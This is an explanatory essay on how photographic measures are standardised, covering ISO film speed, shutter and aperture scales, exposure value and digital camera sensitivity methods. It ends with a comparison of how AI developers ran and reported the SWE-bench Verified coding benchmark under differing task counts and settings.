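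A study of hundreds of negative materials by Nelson and a colleague, Simonds, made the simpler criterion acceptable. They found that the gap between the fractional-gradient speed and the fixed-density speed varied systematically with the average slope of the curve. If every film is developed to the same average slope, the gap is therefore nearly constant, and at the slope the standard adopted it is about one stop. A tester can then measure the fixed-density point, which is easier to find, and estimate the fractional-gradient point from it. Fixing a test condition allowed the standard to use a cruder criterion without losing much of the connection to print quality. The method assumes that new films have curves broadly like those Nelson and Simonds measured, and the gap could be different for a film with an unusual toe.

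A revision of the German standard in the late 1950s had also brought its "optimal" development closer to ordinary practice. By 1960 the American and German tests were very similar and differed mainly in the safety factor.

### The rule for black-and-white film

The international standard ISO 6, in the edition published by ISO (1974), sets out the test as follows:

1. The tester exposes strips of film to a graded series of light intensities, with a lamp that imitates daylight.
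2. The tester develops the strips for different times at 20 °C, in a developer with a prescribed recipe.
3. On each strip's characteristic curve, the tester marks the point M, where the density is 0.1 above that of unexposed film developed in the same way.
4. The tester moves 1.3 log units to the right, to an exposure about 20 times as great, and marks the point N.
5. The tester keeps the strip on which N is 0.80 denser than M, with a tolerance of 0.05 either way, and discards the rest.
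6. The speed is 0.8 divided by the exposure at M in lux-seconds, rounded to the nearest value on a standard list.

Suppose that on the chosen strip the density at M is 0.35, of which 0.25 is fog and the film base, and the exposure there is 0.0021 lux-seconds. At N the exposure is about 0.042 lux-seconds and the density is 1.15, so the strip meets the development condition exactly. Dividing 0.8 by 0.0021 gives 381, and the nearest value on the list is 400, so the film is ISO 400. The standard also allows a logarithmic speed in degrees, which is 1 plus ten times the base-10 logarithm of the arithmetic speed. Here it is 26.8, which rounds to ISO 27°.

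*Calibration Levels of Films and Exposure Devices* (1968), by D. Connelly of Weston's British company, explains how the constant 0.8 links the film to the exposure meter. For an average scene, a good exposure gives the film about ten times as much light as it receives at M. A meter set to film speed S should therefore lead to an average exposure of 8/S lux-seconds, or 0.02 lux-seconds for an ISO 400 film.

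The constant 8 came from large numbers of photographs of different scenes, which observers had judged for acceptable exposure, and Connelly expected further experiments to adjust it. So people's judgements of pictures still affect film speed, even though the laboratory test only measures density. The judgements were fairly consistent between countries. A related constant used to calibrate meters was 12.7 in the German standard, 12.4 in an American paper and 12.3 in Connelly's own calculation. These values differ by about 3 per cent, much less than the error of a third of a stop, or about 26 per cent, that photographers can generally tolerate.

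To get an ISO speed for a product, a maker must test at least twelve samples, collected in four or more sets about a month apart and, if possible, all from different batches. The samples spend three months in storage before the test, as Weston's had. The tester averages the exposures at M and calculates one speed from the average. This procedure is a practical way to handle the variation between batches that had discouraged the Bureau of Standards from naming brands in the 1920s. The speeds on the list are a third of a stop apart, and the permitted error in each measurement, 13 per cent, is about half that interval.

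### One international standard

An international text had existed for twenty years before ISO 6, but it had settled little. In 1948 the Americans proposed their own standard to ISO's photography committee, and nobody sent comments. When ISO put the draft to its 29 national members, 15 approved it, but Germany, France and the Soviet Union did not. ISO accepted the text in 1954 only as a recommendation, with a note on the cover page that the only valid standard in each country was the national one.

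Britain's 1941 standard used the German criterion of a fixed density, and its 1947 standard switched to the American fractional gradient. After the revisions of the early 1960s, Britain, Germany and the United States used nearly the same test, so the main thing left to negotiate was how to write the speed number. ISO 6 kept both the American arithmetic scale and the German degrees. Film boxes came to show the two together, as in "ISO 400/27°", though ANSI's *ISO Speed Standard for Film Speed* notes that people generally leave out the degrees.

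The formula for degrees has an extra 1 in it because the Americans and Germans began with different ideas of how to express speed. Connelly considered the attempt to reconcile the two scales only partly successful, but this hardly matters to anyone using the numbers, because both come from the same test and one formula converts between them.

Eighteen countries approved the 1974 standard, this time including Germany, France and the Soviet Union, and none voted against it. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its own scale, with a speed point at a density of 0.2, until 1987.

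### Exposure index and push processing

An ISO speed applies to film developed as the standard prescribes. Under the 1974 edition, makers could use the same exposures and calculation to find a film's speed in a different developer, but they were not allowed to call the result an ISO speed. The title of the current edition, ISO (1993), refers to "film/process systems", which makes it clearer that the speed belongs to the film and its processing together.

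Photographers can still set their meters to any number. They call this number the exposure index, or EI, a term that had a different meaning before the 1960 standard dropped the official index. Someone whose shutter runs slow might set EI 500 for an ISO 400 film to avoid overexposing it. Someone photographing a dim concert might set EI 800, which gives the film half the usual light, and then compensate by developing it longer, a technique called push processing.

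The longer development used in pushing darkens the negative most where the film has received plenty of light, so the middle tones and highlights can reach a printable density. It does much less for the deepest shadows, where there is little exposed silver to develop, so contrast rises. A pushed film would fail the ISO test, because N would usually be more than 0.80 denser than M.

Claims about pushing film could be far too optimistic. The article on Photomemorabilia describes enthusiasts around 1950 who exposed a film rated ASA 50 as if it were 500, developed it overnight and got printable negatives. The article explains the tenfold gain by three factors that multiply to 12.5. Only the long development increased the film's speed, by up to 2.5 times, and it ruined the negatives in other respects. Choosing subjects with a limited range of tones allowed another doubling. The remaining factor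 of 2.5 was the safety factor in the old ASA rating, which the photographers had used up.

Some films are named for a pushed speed, which is higher than their ISO speed. Ilford's data sheet gives Delta 3200 an ISO speed of 1000, and Kodak gives P3200 T-Max a nominal speed of 800 to 1000. The makers comply with the standard because they do not print "ISO" next to the 3200 on the packaging, but a buyer has to notice the omission. An automatic camera reads the speed as 3200 from the code on the film cartridge, so it exposes Delta 3200 with less than a third of the light that its ISO speed calls for. The photographer then has to compensate in development as far as possible.

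## Shutter and aperture scales with steps of two

A photographer who knows a film's speed controls the exposure with the shutter and the lens opening, or aperture. Shutter makers marked their dials in seconds, so they avoided the rival units that plate makers had, and 1/100 meant a hundredth of a second on any camera. But the steps between shutter settings were uneven and didn't match the steps on the lens, which made it awkward to trade a shorter time for a wider aperture. Apertures did have rival units until about 1900.

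### Numbers for the size of the opening

The f-number is the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of the opening, as seen from the front. A 100 mm lens with a 50 mm opening is at f/2, and with a 25 mm opening it is at f/4. The light depends on the area of the opening, so f/4 admits a quarter as much as f/2. Halving the light requires dividing the diameter by the square root of 2, so the usual series is f/2, f/2.8, f/4, f/5.6, f/8, f/11 and f/16.

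An f-number is inconvenient for working out a shutter time because the photographer has to square it. In the 1880s the Photographic Society of Great Britain adopted the Uniform System (U.S.), which replaced the f-number with its square divided by 16, so f/4 became 1, f/5.6 became 2 and f/8 became 4. The exposure time was then proportional to the number on the lens.

By 1901 there were at least four other systems. The Dallmeyer and Continental systems also used numbers proportional to the exposure time, but with different constants. The lens maker Zeiss had used two scales that worked the other way round, with numbers proportional to the light admitted. The same three openings would have had roughly these numbers:

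| System | f/4 | f/8 | f/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform System | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Dallmeyer | 1.6 | 6.4 | 26 |
| Continental | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| Zeiss, old | 625 | 156 | 39 |
| Zeiss, new | 156 | 39 | 10 |

The systems differed only in their units, but a photographer who mistook one for another could still ruin a picture. A 4 on a lens might mean f/4 or, in the Uniform System, f/8, which admits a quarter of the light. The two Zeiss scales also differed by a factor of four.

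The f-number prevailed partly because it needs only a focal length and a diameter, with no agreed constant. Once lens makers engraved the series above, photographers no longer had to square f-numbers to compare exposures, because each mark halved the light. Between 1895 and 1902 the society, by then the Royal Photographic Society, replaced its own Uniform System (U.S.) with f-numbers. Kodak still put U.S. numbers on many of its cameras in the 1920s.

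An f-number is the ratio of a lens's focal length to the diameter of its aperture, so it doesn't account for light that the glass absorbs or reflects. An f/2 lens that transmits 75 per cent of the light gives the film only as much as an f/2.3 lens that loses no light. Most still photographers accept this error, but cinematographers often use lenses marked in T-stops, which include the loss, because audiences would notice small changes in exposure from shot to shot.

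### Uneven steps on the shutter dial

A typical shutter from before the mid-1950s offered 1, 1/2, 1/5, 1/10, 1/25, 1/50, 1/100, 1/250 and 1/500 of a second. These are round numbers, but the steps between them are uneven, because the time falls by a factor of 2 at some steps and 2.5 at others.

Suppose a meter indicates 1/10 second at f/11, and the photographer switches to 1/25 because the subject might move. The exposure falls by a factor of 2.5, or 1.32 stops. Opening the lens one stop, to f/8, only doubles the light, so the film gets 80 per cent of the correct exposure. With the series that replaced this one, the photographer would go from 1/8 to 1/15 and open the lens one stop, and the two changes would cancel.

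A shortfall of 20 per cent does little harm, since photographers can generally tolerate an error of a third of a stop, but the errors accumulate over several steps. Four steps on the old dial, from 1/10 to 1/250, cut the time by a factor of 25, while opening the lens four stops increases the light only 16 times. Over the whole dial, from 1 second to 1/500, matching eight shutter steps with eight stops of aperture would give the film about half the exposure it needed. A careful photographer could correct for this by setting the lens between its marks, but a mechanism that linked the two controls step for step could not.

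Makers also disagreed about which times to offer. In a forum thread begun by jay moussy, *When did shutter speeds move...?*, owners of old cameras compare their dials. One has a Soviet Kiev from 1955 that goes from 1/50 straight to 1/125 and ends at 1/1250. Another reports from a Leica handbook that the Leica IIIf of the early 1950s adopted an American standard series that ran from 1/25 to 1/1000. If that is right, a standard already existed, but its steps ranged from less than half a stop (1/75 to 1/100) to 1.32 stops (1/200 to 1/500). Cameras that followed it would have shared the same shutter speeds, but the steps between those speeds would not have matched the aperture steps on their lenses.

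### Deckel's exposure values

The even series came in with a product that could not work without it. Friedrich Deckel's German firm made the Compur, a shutter that many camera makers built into their lenses. In the early 1950s it developed a scale that combined shutter time and aperture in a single number, the *Lichtwert* or light value, now usually called the exposure value (EV). For an f-number N and a time of t seconds, it is

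EV = log₂(N² / t)

One second at f/1 is EV 0, and each halving of the exposure adds 1, so f/16 at 1/125, f/11 at 1/250 and f/8 at 1/500 are all EV 15. The photographer read the EV off the meter and set it on the camera, which then linked the shutter and aperture so that choosing a shorter time opened the aperture to match. *Photographic camera with exposure meter*, a patent for a related design, explains that after one simple setting, the user could still choose a fast shutter for a moving subject or a small aperture for depth of field without changing the exposure.

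Most accounts of the date come from collectors, but some trade documents survive. Gebele's patent *Photographic Shutter* (1958), which the inventor assigned to two members of the Deckel family, claims priority from a German application of 7 November 1952. The Deutsches Museum's archive entry *Friedrich Deckel* (1954) lists the firm's own leaflet for a "Synchro-Compur mit Lichtwertskala" (a Compur with a light value scale) and an instruction sheet from the following year. This agrees with the collector Mike Eckman, who writes in *Keppler's Vault 25* that the shutter debuted at the 1954 Photokina trade fair. Eckman dates the first cameras with the shutter to 1955, while a contributor to the forum thread remembers it on Kodak's Retina cameras in 1954.

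According to Eckman, the requirement that each time be double the next made 1/15, 1/30, 1/60, 1/125 and so on the norm, even on cameras without a light value scale. The change took years. Canon had the new series on a camera in 1954, but the first Leica M3s, from about the same time, still had the old one. In 1957 the Japanese maker Topcon released one camera with each series. Meters had to work with both series. One forum member describes a 1954 Gossen meter with a scale for each, and another owns a Weston meter from about 1960 that prints the old times and marks the positions of three new ones in red. The Weston's owner also has a lens brochure, probably from 1970, in which a larger Compur shutter still shows 1/5 and 1/10.

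The locked controls were less successful. Eckman complains that on many German cameras, a photographer who stepped into the shade had to reset the light value with an awkward little lever before doing anything else. Cameras with coupled meters and automatic exposure had made the locked controls obsolete by the early 1960s, but the shutter times remained in use.

So the makers had largely settled the matter before an international standard existed. ISO's *Photography* (1973), the first edition of ISO 516, set a standard for the exposure-time markings on still cameras nineteen years after Deckel's leaflet. Agreement was easier than it had been for film speed because the second was already defined and nobody had to agree on how to develop film. A maker only had to cut a few cams differently and engrave new numbers.

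Some makers may have changed only the numbers on the dial. In Huppert's forum thread *Why is the shutter speed sequence inaccurate by design?* (2000), John Lehman reports testing several Voigtländer and Kodak cameras from the late 1950s. The dials were marked 1/15, 1/30 and 1/60, but the shutters ran at 1/10, 1/25 and 1/50. Lehman suspects that the makers relabelled the old mechanism. Forty years of wear and stiffening oil could also have slowed the shutters, though it would be quite a coincidence for all three speeds to end up at the old values.

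### Adding instead of multiplying

The exposure value covers only the camera's settings. To choose the right one, the photographer also needs the brightness of the scene and the speed of the film. The exposure equation relates all four:

N² / t = L × S / K

L is the average brightness of the scene in candelas per square metre, S is the film's arithmetic speed, and K is the constant manufacturers use to calibrate light meters, commonly 12.5. The left side of the equation describes the camera's settings, and the right side describes the scene and the film.

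The American film speed standard of 1960 proposed a way to use this equation without multiplying, the Additive System of Photographic Exposure, or APEX. It takes the base-2 logarithm of each quantity, which turns the equation into a sum:

aperture value + time value = brightness value + speed value

The aperture value is the number of stops from f/1, so f/8 has a value of 6 and f/16 a value of 8. The time value is the number of stops from one second, so 1/125 second has a value of 7 and 1/500 second a value of 9. A film speed of 100 has a speed value of about 5, and each doubling of the film speed adds 1. A typical sunlit scene, at about 4,100 candelas per square metre, has a brightness value of about 10.

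With ISO 400 film in sunshine, the right side is 10 + 7 = 17. The photographer can use f/16 at 1/500 (8 + 9), f/11 at 1/1000 (7 + 10), or any other pair that adds to 17. Under heavy cloud the scene is about three stops darker, so the total drops to 14, and f/8 at 1/250 works.

The addition works because the four quantities multiply and, to a good approximation, do not interact. Doubling the time doubles the exposure at both f/2 and f/16, on slow or fast film. A shutter setting of 1/500 can therefore have a fixed value, which the photographer can add without knowing the other settings. Token budgets for AI models lack this property because the gain from extra tokens varies from model to model.

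Camera makers never put APEX values on their dials, and once cameras had built-in meters, few photographers needed to do the sum. Traces of the system remain in the "Av" and "Tv" settings on Canon and Pentax cameras, and in the exposure data that digital cameras store with each picture.

### Where equal steps stop being equal

Under the rule photographers call reciprocity, a longer exposure can make up for dimmer light, and brighter light for a shorter exposure. Film departs from this rule at extreme exposures, which is called reciprocity failure. A grain in the emulsion needs to absorb several photons within a fairly short time before the developer will act on it. In very dim light, the effect of the first photon can fade before the next arrives, so part of a long exposure is wasted. Film also becomes less efficient in extremely short, intense exposures, for different reasons.

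Suppose a meter indicates 10 seconds at f/8, but the film needs 20. If the photographer closes the lens by one stop, the meter will indicate 20 seconds, but the film might need 50. One step of time no longer cancels one stop of aperture, and the correction depends on the film. When a contributor to Huppert's thread wanted an evenly spaced series of long exposure times, another jokingly suggested 1, 3, 6, 10, 18, 35 and 60 seconds, to allow for reciprocity failure.

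Even where reciprocity holds, two pictures with the same exposure can look different. Settings of f/2.8 at 1/500 and f/16 at 1/15 are both EV 12 and give negatives of the same density. A cyclist passing at 5 metres per second moves 1 centimetre during the first exposure and 33 centimetres during the second. The first picture shows a sharp cyclist against a blurred background, and the second shows a streak against a sharp background. Exposure value was meant only to match the amount of light, so a photographer who cares about movement or depth of field still has to choose between the combinations.

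### What a marked time means

Even a shutter time given in seconds needs a definition, because a shutter does not open and close instantly. If a shutter takes half a millisecond to open, stays fully open for one millisecond and takes another half millisecond to close, light passes for two milliseconds. The film receives only as much light as it would in one and a half milliseconds from a shutter that opened and closed instantly.

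ISO's *Photography — Camera shutters — Timing* (1986), the second edition of ISO 516, uses the shorter figure, which it calls the effective time. This is measured at the centre of the picture. The theoretical times halve exactly at each step, from 1 second through 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 to 1/2048, and the marks are rounded from them. A shutter set to 15 should therefore open for 1/16 of a second.

The standard allows an error of 0.3 stops for times of 1/125 second and longer, and 0.45 stops for shorter ones. A shutter marked 1/125 could run between about 1/104 and 1/158 and still comply. Lehman's shutter marked 1/30, which ran at 1/25, would be just outside the limit, and the one marked 1/15 would be far outside it.

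The step between neighbouring settings has a separate tolerance. It should be one stop but may be off by 0.45 stops at the longer times, so an acceptable step can be a factor of anything from about 1.5 to 2.7. The old jump from 1/10 to 1/25 would fit that range. The even series made the intended steps equal, but on a mechanical camera the actual steps could still be as uneven as before. The design would no longer make the errors build up in the same direction, however. ISO describes its tolerances as targets that should give good results, not as a test for accepting or rejecting cameras, because what is reasonable depends on the price.

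Real shutters could miss these targets by a wide margin. In *Instruments for the Measurement of Photometric Characteristics of Aerial Survey Cameras*, Chiba, Sayanagi and colleagues timed the shutters of several aerial mapping cameras. A shutter marked 1/100 of a second opened for 5.2 milliseconds, about half as long as it should have. Another, marked 1/200, stayed open 30 per cent too long, which they attributed to a spring weakened by age.

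They also found that aperture and time interact slightly. These shutters sat inside the lens, where a small opening is uncovered sooner and stays clear for longer than a large one. At a marked 1/1000, one shutter had an effective time of 0.67 milliseconds at f/4 and 0.83 at f/8. Closing the lens by those two stops would therefore have cut the exposure to about 31 per cent instead of the intended 25. ISO deals with this by having testers measure such shutters with the lens fully open.

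Simon, Vakulya and Rátosi (2022), in *The Way to Modern Shutter Speed Measurement Methods*, used a method like ISO's on a Soviet Zenit film camera from the late 1970s. They shone a steady light at the front, put a light sensor where the film would go and read the length of the pulse on an oscilloscope. At 1/30 the shutter opened for only 23.4 milliseconds, or 1/43 of a second, an error of almost 30 per cent. The error was 14 per cent at 1/60, 8 per cent at 1/125 and no more than about 4 per cent at 1/250 and 1/500, so only the slowest setting missed ISO's target.

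This test requires access to the film plane, which owners of digital cameras can't reach without taking the camera apart, so Simon and colleagues also photographed a small light on a record turntable. At 33⅓ revolutions per minute, the light moves through 200 degrees a second, so an exposure of a tenth of a second should draw an arc of 20 degrees. An early Canon digital camera was off by 1 or 2 per cent (a few hundredths of a stop) at the longer exposures.

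## Digital camera sensitivity, a standard that permits several methods

Digital cameras use the same shutter and aperture scales as film cameras, and photographers still set a number labelled "ISO". The standard for digital cameras, ISO 12232, was meant to keep that number consistent with film speeds. In the first edition, ISO (1998) wrote that the exposure time and aperture for an ISO 100 camera should also suit ISO 100 film. But the film test did not work for digital cameras, and by 2006 the standard offered five ways to determine the number.

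### Why the film test did not carry over

The film test finds the exposure that gives a density of 0.1 above fog when the film has a fixed contrast. A sensor has no density to measure. Light produces an electrical charge at each point, and the camera can amplify the resulting signal by almost any amount. At ISO 1600 the sensor normally gets a sixteenth of the light it would get at ISO 100, and amplification makes up the difference.

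Dietz and Eberhart point out in *ISO-less?* that no electrical adjustment can change the fraction of arriving light that a sensor records. They photographed a scene with a Sony A7 at ISO 1600, then again at ISO 100 with the same exposure, which made the second picture four stops too dark. After they brightened it on a computer, the two pictures looked essentially identical. Of the 19 cameras they tested, eight Canon compacts behaved like this over their whole range. The others showed visible differences in noise, colour or fine texture, though the higher setting did not always look better.

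ISO (2006) explains that too little exposure leaves an unacceptable amount of noise in the amplified picture. Too much exposure causes clipping, in which bright areas exceed the largest signal the camera can handle and turn uniformly white. There can be several stops of usable exposure between these limits, and a single speed number has to be based on one exposure in that range.

The camera's software also affects how bright a given signal looks in the finished picture. Film needs processing too, but a tester can develop every film to the same contrast. A digital camera's processing is part of the product, and some cameras adjust it for each picture.

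### Five ways to find a number

The exposure index of a picture is 10 divided by the average exposure at the sensor in lux-seconds, so an exposure of 0.1 lux-seconds corresponds to an index of 100. All five methods use this scale, but they choose the exposure differently. Veneer Magazine has reproduced the body of the 2006 edition, which describes them as follows:

| Method | Exposure that sets the number | Who decides |
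|---|---|---|
| Saturation-based speed | The smallest that produces the camera's maximum signal | ISO chose the rule, and a tester measures the exposure |
| Noise-based speed, "first excellent" image | The one at which the signal is 40 times the noise | ISO chose the ratio, and a tester measures the exposure |
| Noise-based speed, "first acceptable" image | The one at which the signal is 10 times the noise | ISO chose the ratio, and a tester measures the exposure |
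| Standard output sensitivity (SOS) | The one that gives a mid-grey of 118 on a scale from 0 to 255 | ISO chose the grey level, but the maker's processing affects the exposure needed to reach it |
| Recommended exposure index (REI) | The average exposure that the maker recommends | The maker |

The saturation-based speed is meant for work such as studio photography, where the photographer can add light and wants the best possible quality. It is 78 divided by the smallest exposure that produces the maximum signal. The constant is larger than 10 because the tester measures at the bright end, and a mid-grey card in the same scene gives the sensor about an eighth as much light. The rule leaves half a stop above a perfectly white surface for glints and reflections.

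For the noise-based speeds, the tester photographs an evenly lit patch and measures how much the values vary within a 64-by-64-pixel square. The ratios of 40 and 10 came from people's judgements of pictures taken at a range of exposures. Jones had used much the same procedure for film in the 1930s, and the digital standard kept the phrase "first excellent" from that work. Compression that discards detail, as in ordinary JPEG files, distorts the noise, so a maker that cannot turn the compression off must not report a noise-based speed.

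Only the first three methods produce what the standard calls an ISO speed. A maker reports the "first excellent" value if it is higher than the saturation-based one, because extra light would then bring little visible benefit. Otherwise it reports the saturation-based value. It can also publish the camera's latitude, which runs from the saturation-based speed to the "first acceptable" one.

The other two methods are based on the finished picture. SOS indicates how much exposure will produce a mid-grey of standard brightness, and does not measure noise. The maker must report the SOS as "variable" for modes in which the amplification varies.

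The recommended exposure index (REI) is 10 divided by the average exposure the camera maker recommends. The maker can choose that exposure by any method, from testing hundreds of pictures to relying on one engineer's taste. Photographers can use REI to set a separate light meter or a flash. But another laboratory cannot show that an REI is wrong, as it could with a saturation-based speed, because REI depends on the maker's own judgement of a good exposure.

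### The same camera at 50, 80 and 100

*ISO Sensitivity and Exposure Index*, a guide from the image-testing software company Imatest, analyzes a single exposure that a camera saved both as a raw file, which holds the sensor data before most of the processing, and as a JPEG.

Imatest measured a saturation-based speed of 75 from the raw file. The SOS should be about 0.71 times as large, or 53, with a plain conversion of that file. The SOS from the JPEG was 110.8. The three numbers round to 80, 50 and 100 under the 2006 table.

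The JPEG's SOS was more than twice that of the plain conversion because the camera's processing compressed the bright tones, giving the curve a shoulder like film's. This protects highlights from clipping and usually makes the picture more pleasing. It also makes the mid-greys brighter relative to the maximum, so they reach 118 with less exposure. The sensor received the same light in both cases. An REI could match any of the three numbers or none, depending on how much exposure the maker preferred.

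Different methods can also rank cameras in a different order. Hsu, Chuang and Hsu (2000), in *Comparisons of the camera OECF, the ISO speed, and the SFR*, measured seven consumer cameras by both noise criteria, using a ratio of 42 for the "first excellent" image. Most such cameras did not reveal their exposure times, so the team put a rotating pointer in the scene and measured how far it moved during the exposure, much as Simon and colleagues later did with a record turntable. The results were:

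| Camera | "First acceptable" speed | "First excellent" speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 100 |
| 2 | 640 | 50 |
| 3 | 800 | 64 |
| 4 | 400 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 100 |
| 6 | 640 | 250 |
| 7 | 320 | 160 |

Camera 3 is five times as fast as camera 5 for someone who will accept a noisy picture, but slower for someone who wants a clean one. The ratio between the two speeds ranges from 1.6 for camera 5 to 12.8 for camera 2, so no single factor could convert one column into the other. These were early digital cameras, and the figures come from one laboratory, but Davis and Walters had the same difficulty with plates that had long toes.

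### What makers disclose

CIPA, the trade association of the Japanese camera industry, introduced SOS and REI in its standard DC-004 in July 2004, two years before they entered ISO 12232. The engineer Kerr explained at the time that CIPA recommended them as replacements for ISO speed. The three older methods have since become rare on consumer cameras.

In DC-004, CIPA asks makers to follow its rules when they state a camera's sensitivity in catalogues and manuals, which in practice means giving an SOS or an REI and identifying which it is. CIPA describes the standard as "not enforceable", although some accounts call it a requirement for Japanese makers. When CIPA revised DC-004 in September 2020, it advised makers to follow the new version for products released six months or more after publication and exempted models already on sale.

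The picture file can carry the same information. CIPA and another Japanese industry association maintain Exif, the format cameras use to store their settings with each picture. Exif can record whether a sensitivity value is SOS or REI. ISO (2019) also recommends recording the exposure index in the file. For a picture merged from several shots, it recommends recording the number of shots and the index of each. This helps someone who already has the file, but a shopper won't see it on a camera's ISO dial.

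The dial also does not show which method the maker used. The 2006 edition advised makers to label the dial "exposure index" or "exposure setting", because it changes the exposure of each picture and not the camera's ISO speed, but makers continued to write "ISO". Ilford had to leave "ISO" off the 3200 on its Delta 3200 film, but a digital camera can have "ISO 3200" on its dial even when the number is only the maker's recommendation.

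### The 2019 revision

The 2019 edition kept the existing methods and accepted much of this practice. It introduced "photographic sensitivity" as a general term for numbers such as SOS and REI, and "sensitivity setting" for the number a camera uses when it takes a picture. According to a note in the standard, cameras often label this setting "ISO" for historical reasons.

Some of the new edition's changes clarify the tests by defining how to find the saturation exposure and explaining when SOS applies to raw files and to processing that varies with the scene. The edition also extends the list of standard values, which had stopped at 10,000, although Nikon and Canon had been selling cameras with settings up to 102,400 since 2009.

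A year later ISO (2020) added another measure, encoding-relative sensitivity, in an optional annex. Like SOS, it depends on the brightness of a mid-grey, but it also works for image files that encode brightness in other ways. The amendment usefully distinguishes sensitivity, which relates exposure to a chosen signal level, from speed, which relates exposure to noise and clipping. A high ISO number usually indicates brightness, though most buyers probably assume it indicates noise. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition in June 2024, so the standard still permits several methods.

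### Stated and measured sensitivity

DxOMark, which tests cameras, publishes a measured sensitivity for each ISO setting. It bases this measurement on the saturation of the raw file, so the maker's JPEG processing does not affect the result. Claff (2014), in *DxOMark ISO Sensitivities*, compared these measurements with the makers' settings. Most cameras measured lower than their settings, typically by about a third of a stop, so a typical camera set to ISO 400 measured about 320.

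Claff suspects that the camera makers were leaving room for highlights, although the pattern resembles the exaggeration that German film makers practised with Scheiner degrees. In Imatest's example, a maker who rated the camera by the SOS of its JPEGs would call the setting ISO 100, while a saturation test would give 75, or 0.4 stops less, even if nobody misreported anything. Claff also notes that DxOMark does not publish its underlying data, so outsiders cannot fully check the measurements. The measured values did rise in proportion to the settings, so going from ISO 400 to 800 still doubled the sensitivity.

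Differences between cameras matter more for comparisons than a shift they all share. Kasson, who tests cameras for a photography blog, compared the Nikon D850 with the Sony a7RIII in 2018. Their lowest standard ISO settings, 64 and 100, are two thirds of a stop apart, but Kasson found a gap of only about a third. The two cameras would therefore differ by about a third of a stop when set to the same ISO number. Kasson tested one camera of each model, with one exposure per camera, and used only the green part of the signal. Asked which camera has the most accurate setting, Kasson is "not sure that question has much meaning".

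### Is the choice of methods worth the confusion?

The best argument for permitting several methods is that no single one suits every camera and purpose. Noise-based speeds are unavailable for a camera that produces only compressed files, and SOS has no single value when the amplification varies. Under the 2006 edition, makers should not report REI for a camera with only sophisticated automatic exposure, because the recommended exposure then changes with the scene.

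Photographers also mostly want the number to give them a well-exposed picture. The maker knows how its processing treats highlights and can recommend an exposure that suits that processing, while a rule based only on the sensor might give darker or lighter pictures than the photographer expects. The choice of method often causes errors of only about a third of a stop, which do little harm to a picture.

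But someone comparing two cameras needs the number to refer to the same quantity on both. In another post, Kasson accepts that there is a case for comparing low-light performance at equal ISO settings, but objects that makers decide those settings differently. AI developers would create a similar problem if each ran a benchmark at the token budget it considered best and published the result under the same name.

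In 2003, Williams, who worked at Kodak, complained in *Debunking of Specsmanship* that camera makers' claims about speed and resolution had created a "bazaar-like atmosphere". Williams expected ISO's standards to allow people to support or refute many of these claims. People can do this with a saturation-based or noise-based speed, but an REI gives them very little to refute.

In its guideline for camera specifications, ISO (2025) argues that imposing standard numerical specifications would hold back innovation and limit customers' choice, but it calls for common definitions so that buyers can compare products. Under the guideline, makers don't have to report any particular feature. If they do report one, the main published figure must be the value at factory settings, and they must state the conditions for any additional figures. Requiring every maker to publish a noise-based speed where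 the camera allows it would fit this reasoning, since it wouldn't limit how noisy a camera could be.

Digital X-ray equipment had a similar history. With X-ray film, the darkness of the picture showed the dose at the detector, but automatic image processing broke that connection, and manufacturers introduced their own exposure indexes. In response, the standard for these systems set a single definition that does not depend on the manufacturer, according to DIN Media, which sells German standards. Agreement may have been easier because an X-ray index only has to indicate a dose, whereas a camera's ISO setting also has to produce a picture that people like. Camera makers could publish both an REI for setting the exposure and a noise-based speed for comparing cameras, as the 2006 edition of the camera standard already allowed.

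## Three developers' scores on one coding benchmark

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, and developers soon routinely reported a score on it when they launched a model. They ran the benchmark in different ways but had no labels to distinguish them, like the SOS and REI labels camera makers could use for ISO numbers, so they reported results from 477, 489 and 500 tasks under the same name.

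### How the benchmark works

The tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each began as an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, which the project's programmers later resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, then edits the code. The tester then runs two groups of automatic checks that the model has not seen. One group failed before the programmers' own repair and passed after it. The other passed both before and after, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model gets credit for a task only if every check passes.

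An earlier and larger set, SWE-bench, contained many tasks that nobody could reasonably solve. In one, a user complained that a program ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden checks required a warning that the setting was going out of use, in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three for each task, and removed any task in which even one reviewer found a serious fault, which was 68.3% of them. It chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many long tasks as it could and drawing the others at random. But the reviewers thought only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

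GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the new one with the best scaffold OpenAI tried. Some of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if impossible tasks had been removed.

### One name, several tests

Developers then ran the 500 tasks in their own ways. They reported these setups, among others:

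| Model | Tasks | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 models (Anthropic) | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | Apparently the same as Claude 4, average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | Reasoning on, average of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, default sampling, average of 5 trials |
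| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, default sampling, average of 5 trials |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | Average of 4 trials |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submission tool, average of 10 trials |

"Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before it acts. The settings for Fable 5 come from two summaries of its system card, by Digital Applied (2026) and Agentpedia. OpenAI used the 477-task subset for several models after o3-mini. Google gave few details with Gemini 2.5 but has since published separate notes on its methods.

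Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic turned reasoning on and went from 5 trials to 25. Reasoning can change how many tasks a model solves, whereas extra trials only make the average steadier. A difference between the two published scores could therefore come from the model, the reasoning setting, or both.

### What the missing tasks could be worth

Suppose a model solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or about 382. Its score on the full set would be 76.3% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 80.9% if it solved them all. For Anthropic's 489 tasks, the same calculation gives a range from 78.2% to 80.4%. The missing tasks can lower a high score much more than they can raise it.

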